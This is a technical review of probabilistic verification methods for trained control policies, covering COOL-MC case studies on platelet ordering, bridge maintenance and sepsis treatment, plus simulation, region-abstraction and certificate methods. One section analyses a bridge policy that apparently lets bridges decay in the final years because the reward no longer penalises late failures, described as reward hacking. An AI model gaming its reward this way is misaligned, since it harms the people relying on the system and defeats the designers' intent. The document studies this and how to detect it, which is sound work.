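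Two rankings of the inputs often accompany these tests. Permutation importance shuffles one input's values among the states while keeping the other inputs fixed, and records how often the chosen action changes. Gradient importance measures how much the network's output changes when an input changes slightly. Neither method rebuilds the chain, so an input can rank high without affecting the risk.

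COOL-MC can label each state with its top-ranked input and use the label in formulas. The label *imp_d* marks states in which the weekday ranks first. Gross suggests the query P=?(F (friday ∧ ¬imp_d)) to detect whether the platelet policy ignores the weekday on Fridays, the last chance to order before the weekend. However, a high probability would not show that the policy ignores the weekday, because an input ranked second can still influence the policy's ordering decision.

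### Fresh and old platelets

Gross pruned the inputs of the platelet policy one at a time. The relative changes below are his, and applying them to the baselines of 2.9% and 1.05% gives the resulting probabilities.

| Pruned input | Chance of *empty* | Chance of *full* |
|---|---|---|
| Units with five days left | +1,048%, to about 33% | −3%, to 1.02% |
| Units with four days left | +883%, to about 29% | +22%, to 1.28% |
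| Units with one day left | slightly lower | +37%, to 1.44% |
| Order on its way | no change | no change |

He concludes that the policy relies heavily on fresh stock to prevent shortages. The size of the effect supports this, but its direction is odd. The pruned network receives a zero for this morning's delivery, so the store appears to hold less stock than it does. A sensible ordering rule would then order more, making stockouts rarer.

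COOL-MC's fallback rule could explain the increase. A network that misses eight fresh units may choose an order that exceeds the 30-unit limit, and the tool then orders nothing. Since the store becomes *empty* only after a day without an order, a few such substitutions on Fridays could greatly raise the probability. Another possible explanation is that the network orders too little when it receives combinations of stock that never occurred in training. A developer can find out which explanation holds by labelling the states in which the network's first choice is unavailable and computing the chance of reaching one.

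Pruning the input for the order on its way has no effect, probably because that input is already zero at every ordering decision. Yesterday's order reaches the shelf before the policy places the next one, so the input is zero by then if the program resets it on delivery. This explanation is simpler than Gross's suggestion that the network has learned to infer enough from the stock alone.

The permutation ranking nevertheless puts this input first in some states, which the store first reaches after about ten steps on average. Shuffling can give the network a pending order when none can exist. Some of these states may also be demand steps, in which the policy has no choice to make. In both cases, the high rank is irrelevant to how the policy orders.

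### What the policy orders

Action labels mark each state with the action that the policy chooses there, so that formulas can refer to decisions. Gross used them to compute the expected time until the platelet policy first orders each quantity. Most of the 31 order sizes appear soon, but the expected time for an order of 19 is about 400 million steps, or more than half a million years. For seven sizes the expected time is infinite, and Gross describes these as never chosen. However, it would also be infinite for a size that the policy orders only in some runs, for example during the first week. The query P=?(F prN) distinguishes the two cases by computing the probability that the policy ever orders quantity N.

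He then replaced every order of 14 units with an order of six. The policy orders 14 in 11.8% of the reachable states, yet the chance of *empty* fell only from 2.9% to 2.87% and the chance of *full* from 1.05% to 1.03%. He thinks the policy places these orders when the store has enough stock to manage with a smaller one.

That is hard to confirm from these figures. The store can hold at most 16 units when the policy orders 14, which is little more than two weekdays' demand. The 11.8% is a share of states, not of days, and the store may rarely be in those states. An order of six is also enough to keep the store from opening empty the next day, even if it runs out by the afternoon. Repeating the test with the label *unmet* from the previous section would show whether more patients go without platelets.

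### Three bridges and one budget

In March 2026, Gross applied the same tests to a policy that maintains three bridges over 20 years. Each bridge is rated on the scale of the US National Bridge Inventory, from 9 (excellent) to 0 (failed), where 4 or below counts as poor. All three start at 7, 8 or 9. Each year the policy chooses one of four options per bridge: nothing (cost 0), minor maintenance (1), major maintenance (2) or replacement (4). The bridges share a budget of 10 for every four years, and unspent money expires. Without maintenance, a bridge drops by at most one level a year.

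Gross made up most of the deterioration rates. Only those for conditions 4 to 7 come from an earlier study of the cables of a single bridge. The percentages therefore describe this model, not real bridges.

The network has four layers of 512 neurons and was trained for 10,000 simulated runs. A run ends when a bridge fails or after 20 years.

| Event within 20 years | Trained policy | Lowest possible |
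|---|---|---|
| A bridge becomes poor (4 or below) | 36.2% | 0 |
| A bridge becomes critical (2 or below) | 11.9% | 0 |
| A bridge fails | 3.55% | 0 |

Unlike in the platelet study, a single policy can achieve all three minimums. A bridge must pass through the poor levels before it fails, so a policy that never lets a bridge become poor also prevents the other two events. Every failure under the trained policy was therefore avoidable within the model.

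Gross also found that the policy has only about a one-in-a-million chance of ever emptying the budget, which he interprets as cautious spending. The action labels suggest another possible explanation. The most frequent choice, in 33.6% of states, is minor maintenance on bridges 1 and 2 and major maintenance on bridge 3, which costs 4, while the budget averages 2.5 a year. If the network picks a combination that the remaining money does not cover, COOL-MC again substitutes the first available action, which here is to do nothing on any bridge. The budget then stays above zero even if the policy is not cautious.

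An action replacement supports this suspicion. When Gross turned every minor repair into a major one, the most frequent choice cost 6 instead of 4, but the chance of an empty budget rose only to about 22 in a million. A policy that matched its spending to the money left should run out far more often once its cheapest repairs double in price. Gross reports that the network never chooses "do nothing on all three bridges". But if the labels record the network's choice before any substitution, there could still be years when nobody repairs anything. Computing the chance of reaching a state where the chosen combination costs more than the budget would settle the question.

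### Is the policy biased toward bridge 1?

Averaged over all reachable states, the policy's output responds most strongly to the year, followed by the position in the four-year budget cycle and the condition of bridge 1. The gradients for the three bridges are 2.09, 1.28 and 0.88. Gross then looked only at states where one bridge is at level 3 or below and the others are at 5 or above.

| Bridge in bad condition | Top-ranked input (gradient) | Rank of that bridge's own condition |
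|---|---|---|
| 1 | condition of bridge 1 (2.74) | first |
| 2 | condition of bridge 1 (1.43) | third (1.11) |
| 3 | year of the budget cycle (4.03) | sixth (1.23) |

He concludes that the policy is biased toward bridge 1 and may neglect bridge 3. The network clearly responds to the bridges unequally, but it is less clear that this causes failures.

In a separate test, Gross gave the network only three values for the condition of bridge 1: 2 for levels 0 to 3, 5 for levels 4 to 6, and 7 for the rest. The failure probability barely changed, from 3.547% to 3.542%. So the policy responds most to the bridge whose exact condition matters little for safety. A gradient measures how much the action scores change, and they can change a lot without changing which action ranks first.

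The low rank of bridge 3 could also have a harmless cause. The most frequent choice gives bridge 3 the most expensive repair of the three, and a policy that repairs a bridge on a fixed schedule does not need to respond to that bridge's condition. The bridges can also differ in the model, and if bridge 1 wears faster, it deserves more attention.

We could answer the question directly by labelling the individual bridges. If *failed3* marks states in which bridge 3 has failed, P=?(F failed3) gives bridge 3's share of the 3.55%. Any neglect of bridge 3 matters only if this share is larger than the bridge's wear can explain.

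Comparisons between different kinds of input are even less reliable, because a gradient depends on the input's units. One step on the budget cycle input covers a third of its range, while one step on the year input covers a twentieth. If the network receives the raw numbers, multiplying each gradient by its input's range moves the budget cycle from second to sixth in the ranking.

### Why late repairs do not pay

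The strong response to the year has an explanation in the reward. If c(a) is the total cost of the chosen maintenance, the reward for a year is

$$rew(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{c(a)}{12} & \text{if the run continues} \\[4pt] 0 & \text{if the run ends} \end{cases}$$

A run ends when a bridge fails, or after 20 years if none does. Counting from year 0, the final decision is in year 19, and its reward is always 0. A failure in year y therefore loses only the rewards of years y to 18, which total at most 19 − y.

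| Year of failure | Reward lost, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 19 |
| 10 | 9 |
| 16 | 3 |
| 18 | 1 |
| 19 | 0 |

The cheapest repair costs 1/12, or about 0.083, in any year before the last. Early on, this is little to spend to protect up to 19 points. A bridge that starts year 16 in condition 4, which is already poor, drops at most one level a year, so it cannot fail before the end of year 19, when failure carries no penalty. Any money spent on this bridge in years 16 to 18 therefore lowers the total reward. The same is true for a bridge in condition 3 or above in year 17, and in condition 2 or above in year 18.

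The best policy under this reward therefore lets bridges decay at the end and may hand over a bridge that is one level from failure. Gross calls such behaviour reward hacking. It can occur even when training succeeds, because it scores higher under the reward formula.

### What the 7.5% proves

To test whether the policy reduces maintenance near the end, Gross remapped the year so that the network always receives a value from the last budget cycle. Years 0, 4, 8 and 12 become 16, years 1, 5, 9 and 13 become 17, and so on. The failure probability rose from 3.55% to 7.5%, which he regards as formal evidence that the policy does reduce maintenance near the end.

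The result proves that the policy's decisions depend on the date and that its late-year decisions, applied for 20 years, let more bridges fail, but not that the deployed policy neglects bridges in years 16 to 19. The altered policy makes late-year decisions about bridges that are only a year or two old, and the training data may have included few such combinations. The extra failures could also occur because the network chooses more expensive repairs when its input is a late year. More of its choices would then exceed the budget, and COOL-MC turns those choices into inaction.

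Gross's remark that the other budget cycles are the same as the baseline may even be evidence against late neglect as a cause of the 3.55%. If he means that he fixed the year to each earlier cycle and again found about 3.55%, then replacing the late-year decisions with early-year ones did not save any bridges. That would fit the reward formula, because a bridge neglected from year 16 onwards will usually fail after year 20, when the model no longer counts it.

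A direct test leaves the inputs alone and looks at what the policy does in the real late years. Let *poor* mark states in which some bridge is at 4 or below, and let *neglect* mark those in which the action actually carried out does nothing for such a bridge. The query is

$$P_{=?}\,(F\,(\textit{year} \ge 16 \wedge \textit{neglect}))$$

Dividing the result by P=?(F (year ≥ 16 ∧ poor)) gives, among runs with a poor bridge in the late years, the share in which the policy leaves one unrepaired. The same calculation for years 12 to 15 gives a share to compare it with. If the share is much higher in the late years, the deployed policy neglects those years, and if the shares are similar, it does not. Both queries need only new labels on the existing chain, provided that exploration does not stop at the first poor bridge.

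A second query, P=?(F (failed ∧ year = 20)), gives the chance of a failure in the final step. These failures count toward the 3.55% but do not reduce the reward, so training does nothing to prevent them.

### An optimal policy for sepsis

The bridge policy fell short of the best achievable result, which gave a reason to look for faults. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (February 2026) found a possible weakness even in a policy that achieved the best possible result.

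Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection. *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) models its treatment using the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients. At each four-hour step, the policy chooses one of five doses of intravenous fluid and one of five doses of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), giving 25 possible treatments. The reward is 1 if the patient is alive after 90 days and 0 otherwise, so without discounting the average reward equals the survival probability.

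Treatments chosen at random achieve a survival probability of 0.78 in this model, the same as the doctors' estimated policy. This is partly because Choudhary and colleagues had too little data to estimate the effect of treatments that doctors gave in a particular state no more than 20 times. They assign these treatments the average effect of the more common ones, so a reckless choice has the same result in the model as picking at random among reasonable ones.

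Gross first computed that the chance of survival ranges from 0.633 under the worst possible policy to 0.8751 under the best. No treatment can reduce the chance of reaching a state of severe organ failure below 44%, so reaching such states often doesn't necessarily mean the policy is flawed.

He then trained a network in two stages. In the first, behavioural cloning, the network learned to copy the optimal policy's action in each state. In the second, he continued the training using PPO with a shield, a component that replaces forbidden actions. This shield treated every suboptimal action as forbidden and replaced it with a randomly chosen optimal one, so the training runs contained only optimal treatment.

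The trained policy achieves the maximum survival probability, 0.8751. About 22% of patients survive without ever receiving fluid or vasopressors, 54% at some point receive the maximum dose of fluid without vasopressors, and 10% receive the maximum dose of both. The shield was presumably off during the check, because pruning an input could not have lowered survival otherwise.

The network copied an optimal policy that Storm had already computed, so matching the optimum is a modest result. A network was trained because Storm's policy works only with state numbers. The network takes 47 clinical measurements as inputs and could in principle choose treatments for patients outside the model. How well it would do this depends on which measurements it uses.

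### Why the survival figure cannot show this

Pruning showed that the amount of fluid the patient received in the previous four hours matters far more than the other inputs. Removing it caused the largest drop in survival, and the permutation ranking put it first in 93.4% of states. Gross suspects that the policy has learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition.

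Neither the average reward nor the verified survival probability can reveal such a habit, because the network affects them only through the action it chooses in each state of the model. Two networks that choose the same actions in all 716 states induce the same chain, even if one relies on the previous dose and the other on blood pressure, so every formula about the patients' outcomes or treatment has the same probability for both.

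The network can also easily learn to use the wrong input, because each state in the model always comes with the same 47 numbers, the averages of its cluster of patients. A given previous dose therefore always appears with the same condition, and the network can use the dose to recognise the state. In another hospital, doctors may give less fluid to equally sick patients. The dose would then suggest the wrong state, and the policy might undertreat them. The verification does not cover this case, because it tests the network only on the 716 sets of averages.

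However, the ranking alone does not show that the policy follows a crude rule. The policy chooses optimally throughout the model, so it must use other inputs wherever the previous dose is not enough to identify the best treatment. The previous dose can also be legitimate information. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (2020) points out that leaving past treatment out of the state assumes that past treatment affects the future only through the other measurements. Choudhary and colleagues say that doctors should change vasopressor doses gradually, which is impossible without knowing the last dose.

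To test whether the policy is following the previous fluid dose, as suspected, a developer could raise that dose by one level in every state, leave the other 46 inputs alone, and record how the new dose changes. If the new dose usually rises by one level too, the policy is following the previous one. If the new dose changes irregularly, the network is more likely using the previous dose to distinguish states. Some of the altered inputs would describe implausible patients, so the test should only use combinations that occur in the hospital records.

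The drop in survival after pruning is also hard to interpret as a measure of harm. A pruned network may choose treatments that doctors rarely gave, and the model assigns these an average effect, so the real harm could be much greater. Choudhary and colleagues warn against using the model to draw any conclusions about actual treatment.

### Tracing the failures themselves

All these tests examine an altered policy or the sensitivity of a network, but we can also examine how the original policy fails. *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (2023) defines a counterexample as a smallest part of the model that contains behaviour that violates a requirement. For a requirement with a step limit, a list of the most probable failing runs can be used instead.

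In the three-state shop, three runs from high stock end in a stockout within three days.

| Run | Probability |
|---|---|
| high, low, empty | 0.010 |
| high, high, low, empty | 0.009 |
| high, low, low, empty | 0.002 |

If the requirement is a chance below 1.5%, the first two runs are enough to prove a violation, because their probabilities add up to 1.9%. In both, the shop runs out the day after stock first becomes low, so the policy has time for only one order. Every state in the list can occur, which is not true of the inputs in a pruning test. For the platelet policy, such a list would show on which weekdays the store runs out and what the policy ordered beforehand.

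A manager may also want to understand one particular stockout. Suppose the store was empty on Monday morning after an order of six on Friday. Would an order of 14 have prevented this, given the weekend's actual demand? Action replacement does not answer this, because it averages over every possible demand. *Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes* extends temporal logic with an operator for such questions. The operator changes the policy but keeps the random events of the observed run.

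Replaying the recorded demand with the larger order shows what would have happened to the platelet stock, because demand does not depend on what the bank orders. Nobody can replay the illness of a patient who died of sepsis. The transition probabilities describe how often similar patients survive under each treatment, but not whether this patient would have survived under a different one. Answering that requires further assumptions about what the random events were.

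## Policies whose state space is too large to enumerate

COOL-MC builds every state that a policy can reach, and the number of states multiplies with each quantity the model tracks. If a store holds P products in A age classes, and each class can have any of L stock levels, there are

$$L^{A \times P}$$

combinations. With 21 levels, from 0 to 20 units, this gives:

| Products | Age classes | Combinations |
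|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 441 |
| 1 | 5 | 4,084,101 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.7 × 10¹³ |
| 10 | 5 | 1.3 × 10⁶⁶ |

Storing a single eight-byte number for each combination takes 33 megabytes for one product with five age classes and 133 terabytes for two.

A fixed policy usually reaches far fewer states, but even these can become too numerous to enumerate as the system grows. The platelet policy reaches 5,209 states, or about 370 stock situations for each of the 14 combinations of weekday and phase. If two such products shared a delivery van and every pair of situations could occur, the chain would have about 1.9 million states and 220 million transitions, which a large computer could hold. Three products would give about 720 million states and more than a trillion transitions. Temperatures and angles are harder still because they vary continuously and so have infinitely many values.

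When a policy has too many states to list, developers can still verify it by using simulated runs to estimate the probability of a safety violation, grouping the states into regions, or looking for a function that proves a limit on that probability.

### Estimating a probability from simulated runs

Statistical model checking estimates the probability that a formula is true from the share of simulated runs in which it holds, and adds a margin of error. Its memory use does not grow with the number of states, because the simulator does not have to store past states (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024, *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*).

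Neural policies are easy to include in simulation. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes a method by Gros and colleagues (not the Gross of COOL-MC) that feeds each simulated state to the network and carries out the action it returns. The method still requires an executable formal model of the environment.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of runs. If the true probability is p and the formula is true in a share p̂ of n independent runs, then

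$$\Pr\big(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2\exp(-2n\varepsilon^2)$$

To keep the chance of an error of ε or more below δ, the developer therefore needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

An error of one percentage point with 95% confidence requires 3.689/0.0002, or 18,445 runs. An error of 0.1 points requires a hundred times as many. The required number of runs does not depend on the number of states, so a store with ten products needs no more runs than a store with one, although each run takes longer.

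Budde and colleagues advise against using this formula for probabilities because it requires too many runs. They recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses the binomial distribution to find the values of p compatible with the observed count. It needs at most 9,701 runs for the same precision, and far fewer if the probability is close to 0 or 1. For the platelet policy, about 29 of 1,000 runs would have an empty store. The interval would extend from about 2% to 4.1%, which is enough to show that the policy meets a 5% limit.

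The stated confidence is wrong if the developer recomputes the interval after every run and stops once it is narrow enough. When the runs so far happen to contain few failures, the interval is narrow and the developer stops early, so too many of the accepted estimates are too low. The developer can instead use a small batch for a rough estimate, calculate from it how many more runs are needed, and divide the permitted 5% chance of error between the two stages.

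Budde and colleagues found that, of ten tools that let the user choose the margin of error, only two defaulted to a method with a proven guarantee, and PRISM was not one of the two.

Estimates of average cost can be even less reliable. In one of their examples, a large value occurs in about one run in 1,000. They simulated 500 runs at a time and computed the usual 95% interval for the mean, which contained the true mean only 39% of the time. Most batches did not include the rare run, so nothing in the data indicated that the true mean was higher than the estimate.

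### Rare events

Suppose a developer simulates n independent runs and none of them fails. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n. A thousand runs without a stockout show only, with 95% confidence, that the risk per run is below about 0.3%.

The lowest possible chance of an empty platelet store is 3.14 × 10⁻¹⁰, and confirming a risk that low takes about ten billion simulated runs without a stockout. At a millisecond per run, this would take one processor core almost four months. The test would probably fail, because ten billion runs of a policy with exactly this risk contain about three stockouts on average.

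Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by making the rare event more common in the simulation and correcting for the change. Suppose a shop runs out only after three days of exceptional demand in a row, each with a probability of 1%, so the risk is one in a million. The developer raises the daily probability to 50% in the simulator. One run in eight then ends in a stockout, and each stockout has a weight of (0.01/0.5)³, or 0.000008. The average over all runs is 0.125 × 0.000008, which is again one in a million. With 1,000 runs, the standard error is about 8% of the estimate. Ordinary simulation would need around 143 million runs for the same precision.

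Importance splitting leaves the probabilities unchanged and starts new runs from those that have come closer to the event. The developer simulates 10,000 first days, of which about 100 have exceptional demand, and starts 10,000 second-day runs from those 100. After doing the same for the third day, the developer multiplies the three observed shares to estimate the event's probability. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) explains that the result depends heavily on where the runs are split. Most runs end before reaching the event if there are too few stages, while the extra simulation takes up most of the time if there are too many.

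These methods usually give weaker guarantees than plain sampling. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) notes that they typically report a single estimate, or an interval that is correct only in the limit of many runs. An importance sampler can also miss a cause of failure. If the altered simulation makes cancelled deliveries rarer, and cancelled deliveries also lead to stockouts, most batches will give too low an estimate, and the output may show no sign of the error. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator whose guarantee holds for a finite number of simulations.

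### When sampling is the better choice

Sampling is the obvious choice if the chain does not fit into memory and the limit is a few percent. According to Budde and colleagues, sampling tools easily beat exhaustive ones in competitions that accept statistical guarantees. Sampling also works for a policy with memory of past sales, because the simulator can keep the network's memory from one step to the next.

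For small chains, exact computation is precise on rare events and can also detect small differences between policies. For example, replacing the platelet policy's orders of 14 units with orders of 6 changed the chance of an empty store by 0.03 percentage points. Detecting that difference with independent simulations would take about 2.4 million runs of each policy.

Simulation also requires a fixed policy, so it does not directly give the best or worst probability that any policy could achieve. Because the sample may miss some reachable states, simulation cannot prove that a condition holds in all of them, as the rule about recovery from stockouts requires.

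When a formula has no time limit, the simulator also has to determine whether a run that has not yet reached the event still can. This generally requires storing the states visited so far, which removes the memory advantage of simulation.

### Why checking single decisions is not enough

Another group of tools can prove that a network's output obeys a rule for every input in a region. For example, a developer could use one to prove that an ordering network always orders at least ten units when stock is below five. Marzari and colleagues describe two main approaches. Some tools translate the network and the rule into constraints and search for an input that breaks the rule, which can take exponential time. Others calculate upper and lower bounds on the output, layer by layer. This is faster, but the bounds may be too wide to show whether the rule holds. If so, the tool splits the region and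 tries again.

These tools are the most mature in the field, and some are fast. For an aircraft collision-avoidance network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map all the inputs that lead to an unsafe output, while a sampling-based method covered about 90% of them in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%.

Even a proof that covers every input does not show how often the system fails over time. In the three-state shop, the policy follows the rule "order whenever stock is low" in every state, and no other action would be safer, yet the shop has a 67.3% chance of running out within 100 days. The risk comes from demand and delivery times, which a check of the network alone does not include.

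A policy that makes mostly correct decisions can still be unsafe, like the taxi network in the third section. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) gives a similar example, a Frozen Lake policy whose only mistake is a step towards a hole.

Some methods follow the network and its environment through time. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) start with a range of possible states, calculate the range after one step, and repeat this up to the horizon. If the requirement holds throughout these ranges, the system is safe. They also developed an exact method and proved that the problem is undecidable for formulas without a time limit.

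Their guarantees cover every possible behaviour of the environment, regardless of its likelihood. This makes sense for a robot whose disturbances stay within known limits. In the platelet model, however, demand can reach 20 units on any day. A worst-case analysis would assume demand of 20 units every day, and since the store holds at most 30, every ordering policy would fail.

In the survey's comparison of tools, only three methods reason over several steps. Marzari and colleagues also found no standard benchmarks for multi-step verification, which they attribute to the difficulty of modelling dynamics, uncertainty and temporal requirements. Without shared benchmarks, developers tested the following methods on different problems and horizons, so it is hard to tell which works best.

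### Grouping states into regions

In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Bacci and Parker combined bounds on a network's decisions with probabilistic model checking. Their algorithm, MOSAIC, replaces the infinitely many states of a continuous system with a finite number of regions. Each region is a box with a lower and an upper limit for every variable.

In an invented example, a neural controller runs a vaccine fridge that must not exceed 8 °C. Each hour, the controller either cools, which lowers the temperature by one degree, or idles, which raises it by one degree. Cooling fails one time in ten, and the temperature then also rises by one degree. The controller cools at 5.6 °C and above. The developer wants to limit the chance of exceeding 8 °C within three hours from any starting temperature between 5 and 6 °C.

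1. MOSAIC calculates bounds on the network's output over the region. If they do not show that the network takes the same action everywhere, it halves the region and repeats the calculation. This gives one part from 5 to about 5.6 °C, where the controller idles, and another from there to 6 °C, where it cools.
2. For each part and each possible outcome, it calculates a region that contains all the next states. The lower part moves to 6–6.6 °C. The upper part moves to 4.6–5 °C with probability 0.9 and to 6.6–7 °C with probability 0.1.
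3. It treats the new regions in the same way until it reaches the time limit. Any region that overlaps the unsafe states counts as a failure.
4. The regions form an MDP in which the "action" is the part of the region that contains the true state. PRISM computes the highest probability of failure, which is an upper bound for every starting point in the region.

If the fridge starts in the lower part of the region, it exceeds 8 °C after two cooling failures in a row, which have probability 0.01. If it starts in the upper part, it exceeds 8 °C after three, which have probability 0.001. The bound for the whole region is the higher value, 0.01. If the developer wants a tighter bound for some starting points, MOSAIC can split the initial region and bound each part separately.

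A policy may be safe even if its bound is high. With two or more variables, a box usually includes combinations of values that never occur, such as the highest speed at the steepest angle. The calculation also includes the states that would follow from those combinations, and the overestimate can grow with every step.

Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on two standard control problems, balancing a pendulum and balancing a pole on a moving cart. The networks had three layers of 64 neurons, and each action had a 20% chance of being carried out twice.

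| Problem | Variables | Horizon | Regions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 7 steps | about 160,000, or 225,000 after refinement | about 50 minutes |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 7 steps | up to about 75,000 | about 30 minutes |

MOSAIC proved that large sets of starting positions were safe for seven steps, a short time compared with training episodes of up to 1,000 steps. In the standard version of the cart problem, seven steps take about 0.14 seconds.

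*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) extends the approach to policies that choose actions probabilistically. The probability of an action can differ between states in the same region, so the paper uses an interval MDP, which gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single value. The checker assumes the worst value in each range.

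Wide probability ranges can quickly make the bound much too loose. Suppose the controller idles with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, depending on where in the region the state lies, and three idle steps in a row cause a failure. The bound is 0.3³, or 2.7%, although the true risk could be as low as 0.1%. Bacci and Parker therefore split regions where the network's probabilities vary most. They also replaced boxes with polyhedra, whose sloping sides can exclude many of the impossible combinations.

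More recent work applies interval MDPs to systems whose behaviour is only partly known. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) uses the intervals to represent uncertainty about how accurately a system estimates its state from images. Its running example is a trained network that drives a car up a hill. The method also tests whether the model still fits when the system moves to a new environment.

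The ranges can also be estimated from sampled runs, as *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes, but the final guarantee then holds only with a stated confidence. They can instead be derived from a known limit on how much a small change in the current state can change the next one. This avoids the sampling error but can add transitions that never occur.

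### Proving a bound with a certificate

A certificate is a function V that assigns a number to each state, roughly representing how close the state is to danger. Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, state the usual conditions. In slightly simplified form, they are

$$V(s) \ge 0 \ \text{ in every state}, \qquad V(s) \ge 1 \ \text{ in every unsafe state},$$

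$$\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s] \le V(s) + \beta \ \text{ in every safe state}$$

where s′ is the next state and β ≥ 0 is the largest permitted average rise per step. If they hold, then for a run that starts in s₀,

$$\Pr(\text{unsafe within } N \text{ steps}) \le V(s_0) + \beta N$$

If each run stops when it first becomes unsafe, the average of V after N steps is at most V(s₀) + βN. V is at least 1 in the runs that became unsafe and never negative in the others, so the share of unsafe runs cannot exceed this average.

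The three-state shop has a simple certificate.

| Stock | V today | Average V tomorrow | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | 0 | 0.1 × 1/9 = 1/90 | 1/90 |
| low | 1/9 | 0.2 × 1/9 + 0.1 × 1 = 11/90 | 1/90 |
| empty | 1 | not needed | not needed |

If stock starts high, the chance of a stockout within three days is therefore at most 3/90, or 3.3%. The exact value is 2.1%, but no other V gives a lower three-day bound under these conditions. The chance of a stockout within 30 days is 28%, and the bound is 33%. For periods of 90 days or more, the bound is at least 100% and no longer useful.

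These values of V come from the expected time to a stockout, divided by 90 days and subtracted from 1. The expected time is 90 days from high stock, which gives V = 0, and 80 days from low stock, which gives V = 1/9.

If β is zero, V never rises on average and is called a supermartingale, and the bound holds for any length of time. In the shop, no such bound can be below 100%, because a stockout is certain eventually. *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions* (2019) describes a similar obstacle in continuous systems with constant random disturbances, so it allows V to rise and limits the guarantee to a fixed period. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) shows that some established conditions can still yield bounds of 100% or more, and proposes tighter ones.

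Like the network checks above, the conditions involve only a single step, but they prove something about whole runs because they include the environment's probabilities and link each state's value to those of its successors. The verifier doesn't have to follow the system through time, which helps with long horizons and continuous states.

It is difficult to find V and prove the conditions in every safe state. Mazouz and colleagues studied systems in which a neural network predicts the next state and random noise is added. They divided the safe states into regions and bounded the network's output between two linear functions in each region. An optimiser then searched for a suitable polynomial V. The method worked for networks with several layers and hundreds of neurons per layer. The policy may still be safe if the resulting bound is too weak, because another V might give a stronger bound.

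### Value functions as certificates

Many reinforcement learning methods already estimate a value function, which gives the expected discounted reward from each state under the current policy. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that a value function can serve as a certificate if the reward has the right form.

The simplest case is the requirement that a run returns to some target states again and again. The reward is 1 in every target state and 0 elsewhere, so the value V^π cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ). The certificate is the shortfall from this maximum:

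$$W(s) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Outside the target, W must fall on average by at least some fixed amount per step. It does so because the reward gets closer and is therefore discounted less.

For example, under Policy B from the second section, the shop runs out with probability 0.002 a day and recovers with probability 0.1. With stock as the target and γ = 0.9, W is 0.09 when the shop has stock and 5.31 when it does not. When the shop is out of stock, the average of W on the next day is 0.1 × 0.09 + 0.9 × 5.31 = 4.79, which is lower than 5.31, so the condition holds.

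The theorem assumes a set of states that contains the starting point and that the system never leaves. From every state in this set, the policy must reach the target with probability 1, and the expected time to reach it must stay below a single finite bound. More complex formulas also require either knowing where the policy can get stuck or using a second type of reward, which discounts only some of the steps. The theorem does not apply to a value function trained on ordinary ordering costs.

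The assumptions ensure that a certificate exists, but a developer does not have to prove them. If a function satisfies the certificate's conditions in every state of the set, the guarantee holds however the developer obtained the function. A network that only approximates the value function could therefore still provide a valid certificate.

Abate and colleagues have not yet tested their certificates on policies whose state space is too large to enumerate. They used a 20 by 20 grid and calculated the value functions exactly. For each of eight requirements, they compared a policy that satisfies it with probability 1 to one that does not. The certificates were valid for all the satisfying policies and none of the others, and PRISM confirmed the results. They leave learned value functions and continuous states to future work. If a learned value function fails the check, the cause may be an approximation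 error rather than a fault in the policy.

The theorem also covers only requirements that hold with probability 1, so it cannot certify a 5% limit. For policy B, the certificate proves that every stockout eventually ends, but it does not prove that long stockouts are rare.

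## When the model of demand or wear is wrong

Enumeration, sampling and certificates all take the transition probabilities as given. The platelet policy's 2.9% chance of an empty store holds for Gross's model, and it applies to a real blood bank only if the model describes that bank's demand well enough. A mean cost from simulated runs of the same model has the same weakness. Averages from live operation, such as Alibaba's stockout rate, don't depend on a model of demand, but they describe only the period measured.

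### Two stockouts in 1,000 days

Under policy B from the second section, a shop with stock runs out the next day with probability 0.002. Suppose the shop estimated this probability from records of 1,000 days with stock, two of which were followed by a stockout. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from about 0.0002 to 0.0072.

| Daily chance of running out | Chance of a stockout within 100 days | Long-run share of days without stock |
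|---|---|---|
| 0.00024 (lower limit) | 2.4% | 0.24% |
| 0.002 (best estimate) | 18.1% | 1.96% |
| 0.0072 (upper limit) | 51% | 6.7% |

A model checker can compute each row to many decimal places, but it cannot establish which row is right. It is therefore uncertain whether Policy B meets the 20% limit. The last column, an aggregate metric, varies even more in relative terms.

More data narrows the estimate slowly. With 20 stockouts in 10,000 days, or 27 years, the probability of a stockout within 100 days could still be between 12% and 27%. A retailer with 1,000 similar products collects that much data in 10 days, but can pool it this way only if the products all have the same stockout probability.

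### Demand that the platelet model rules out

Gross cuts off daily demand at 20 units and rescales the remaining probabilities so they add up to one. He notes that this slightly distorts the tail. The omitted probability can be calculated from the Poisson formula.

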